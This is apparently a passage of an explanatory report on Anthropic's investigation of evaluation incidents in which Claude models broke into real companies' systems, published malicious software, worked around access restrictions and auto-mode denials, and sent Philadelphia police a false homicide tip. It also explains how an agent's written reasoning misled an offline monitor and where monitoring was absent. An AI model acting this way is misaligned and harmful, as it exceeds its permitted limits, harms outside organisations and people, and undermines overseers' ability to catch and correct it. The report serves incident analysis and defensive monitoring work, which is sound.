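| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Suspected the internet was real but reasoned its way back to a simulation | Ignored strong evidence, and might not have stopped if it had doubted the simulation |
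| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Stopped once it realised the system was real | The stop may have been luck |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's machine after its own target became unreachable | Not yet found | Less worrying, because it had tried to quit (preliminary) |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious. The model spent most of the run trying to get an account on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from, and looked for money to pay for a phone number. The July report had already called this behaviour less than ideal, but only further methods showed how little of it the simulation explained.

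### Four ways of examining a transcript

#### Reading the reasoning

The investigators mainly read what the model did and what it wrote before each action. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

Anthropic checked this interpretation by showing each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and taken no position in the rest.

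Some of that gap may be justified, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have discounted some realistic details. But it's hard to justify discounting nearly all of them over almost 1,900 actions, especially as the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

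The internal research model did run such tests and still reached the wrong answer. It judged 31% of the evidence from that period to be real, compared with 66% when a separate copy assessed each piece alone.

#### Asking questions

Investigators can also cut off a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question from a human and see how the model answers. Soon after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but almost none did by the time it published. It also admitted possible harm more often when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

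However, the wording of a question can change the answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When investigators asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the permission did not extend that far. The follow-up question strongly suggests the right answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the model believed during the attack.

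#### Re-running from a chosen point

A transcript records what an agent did once. Investigators can learn more by returning to a point just before a harmful action, changing one piece of evidence and rerunning the model many times. If its behaviour changes, the altered evidence probably influenced the action. Anyone with the model and the transcript can run this test, which a fraud investigator has no way to run on a human suspect.

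For Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared evidence that the target was real with evidence that the attack was unauthorised:

| What investigators added | Re-runs in which the model accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A firm instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

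Evidence about permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not, because Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real. A monitor that checked only whether an agent recognised its target as real would therefore have checked the wrong thing in this incident.

Realistic clues at one key point raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the clues. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had been the main reason for its behaviour, weakening that belief should have made more difference. The model stopped trying to publish on the real site when a message stated unambiguously that it was connected to the public internet, though in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.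 So the belief probably had some effect, but doubt alone wasn't enough to stop the model.

Re-running also weakened one of July's more hopeful findings. The internal research model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better. When investigators re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be about 43%. It would be lower if whatever kept the model going at first also kept it going later. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but in either case, one good outcome in one transcript was poor evidence that the model was safe.

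Two of the experiments suggest simple precautions. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, so instructions given at the start of a long run may need repeating. When investigators gave the internal research model a way to end a task it could no longer complete, without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working.

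Re-running has limits as a forensic method. The model sees the earlier part of the transcript, including any harmful actions it has already taken, and may continue the pattern. In longer re-runs, another Claude model simulates the results of each action, which may not match what the real systems would have returned. Language models also graded most of the answers and actions, and staff couldn't check them all. Comparisons between versions of the same transcript are more trustworthy than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict with one version will usually be too strict with the other.

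#### Looking at internal activity

The fourth method is meant to detect what a model represents internally but doesn't write down. One tool turns the model's internal activity into a short plain-language description. Another measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty in such passages than in comparable ones. This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the first tool sometimes makes things up, and the 19% would be more informative alongside the rate at which it wrongly describes simulated systems as real. Anthropic treats these results as suggestive at most.

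The company trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the mistake in July was to take the written reasoning at face value. Re-running doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly, and it did more than the other methods to distinguish what Claude wrote from what affected its behaviour.

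### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The testing tool tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower.

The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. This makes the results difficult to apply to real incidents. On a simulated test, a model that behaves recklessly only in actual simulations can score the same as a much more dangerous model that treats any environment as a simulation whenever this suits its task.

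The company's pre-release checks hadn't predicted the incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now tests for this combination, but only because the incidents drew attention to it.

### An outside investigation

Everything described so far is Anthropic's account of its own models. The company has an interest in how serious the incidents look, and it has already revised its conclusions once. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can at least check its interpretation of the worst incident.

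Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. The wider access matters because an investigator who sees only the incidents can't tell whether the same behaviour was common in runs that did no damage.

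### How an agent's reasoning misled the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its existing safeguards, including its offline monitor and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, would have caught the first three incidents.

| Model involved | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed the incident | Would have denied 66% of actions |
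| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have denied 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm | Would have denied 7%, too few to rely on |

The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. When the investigators showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions. The reasoning had therefore made the monitor much worse at judging evidence it could otherwise interpret correctly. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they accepted the models' explanation.

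A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is in a similar position to the fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case, who already knew their colleague's conclusion when they checked the match. The reasoning is useful evidence about what the agent was trying to do, but it also gives the monitor a ready-made interpretation from the party under investigation.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed and described the harm it caused, which was hard to see from its actions alone. One solution would be to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag a transcript if either run finds a problem. That would cost more and produce more false positives, but a large disagreement between the two runs would be a good reason to send the case to a person. Anthropic says it is working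 to make the monitor harder to sway, and has meanwhile added another classifier aimed at incidents like these.

The offline monitor and the auto-mode classifier failed on different incidents, so together they would have covered all three. Three cases are too few to show that this would usually happen.

A third safeguard, the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks, would have blocked every run almost immediately. They react to the instructions, which describe an attack exercise, so evaluators must turn them off to measure how good a model is at such exercises.

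### Where nobody was watching

None of these monitors could have caught the incidents at the time, because Anthropic didn't run them on the tests involved. The company had put much of its effort into monitoring its employees' coding agents, and it acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those in outside companies' environments. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

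In the tests, models were instructed to attack things and ran for many hours without a person involved and without the safeguards that customers get. If the isolation failed, there was little else to stop them. Tests understandably seemed less urgent because everything inside them was supposed to be fictional and they had no access to the company's sensitive systems.

Some tests give the model internet access on purpose. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests of this kind.

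Checking for an open connection before each test would have taken far less work than searching 481 million transcripts afterwards. Many of the measures that Anthropic says could have prevented the incidents are also ordinary, such as stating in the prompt which systems were off limits, or reading more of the transcripts and network logs.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A less serious incident from the same summer took much longer to come to light than Anthropic's search took to find the other three in July. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False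 Homicide Tip* (2026), the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

The instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not cover forms in general. A list of forbidden actions will always leave something out, so it would be safer to forbid an agent on live websites from submitting anything except on sites the testers have approved.

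The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Officials didn't explain why the system marked it. The system may have detected something suspicious, or it may mark many vague tips as spam, including some from real witnesses.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police's timeline. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. Nearly 90% of the 81-day delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster reporting alone would have changed little. Nine days is still a long time to wait before telling the police about a false tip, particularly since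 Anthropic had started notifying the victims of the July incidents within three days of finding them.

A false tip is also hard for a monitor to detect. Filling in forms is one of the most common things agents do on the web, and this form contained no malicious code or stolen password. The monitor would have to identify the kind of site and detect that the agent couldn't have witnessed anything. A search for break-ins as severe as the first four could reasonably miss such a transcript.

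The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. In others, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a special access token, or exploited a basic software flaw on someone else's server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In most of them, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and got around an obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The break-ins had also begun with exercises that the models couldn't finish.

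### Blocking actions before they happen

Offline monitoring could have shortened the delays, but it couldn't have prevented a tip or a break-in that took only a few seconds. The blocking classifier that Anthropic introduced in August runs during tests. It checks for escape attempts, aggressive probing of the test environment, and unexpected internet access.

This classifier ends the whole task, so the agent gets no second attempt, whereas auto mode denies one action and lets the agent choose another. In a limited number of re-runs with auto mode, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar. It attempted only fairly simple workarounds and kept getting blocked, but Anthropic didn't test this enough to say how often it would eventually have succeeded.

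Anthropic reports that its new classifier reliably catches the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. Because Anthropic built the classifier in response to those incidents, this is a minimum requirement, not an independent test. Anthropic could learn more by having outside testers invent escapes its engineers haven't seen.

Training needs a different version of the classifier, because a model that practises thousands of times against a blocker might learn to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it made the change, and at the end of August some still needed human review or an updated classifier.

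It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. Before each test, they should confirm that the environment is sealed and the challenge can be solved. The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor that has been given the limits should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, stop any run that exceeds them and alert a person.

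The Philadelphia tip reveals a gap in this approach. A classifier that looks for unexpected internet access would not flag an agent that is supposed to be on the web, and the agent that wrote the tip didn't need to escape from anything. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like this.

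Cutting access makes the tests less realistic and may hide the kind of mistake a model would make with customers. But the people who receive the forms shouldn't have to be part of the test until a monitor can distinguish a harmless form from a false police report.
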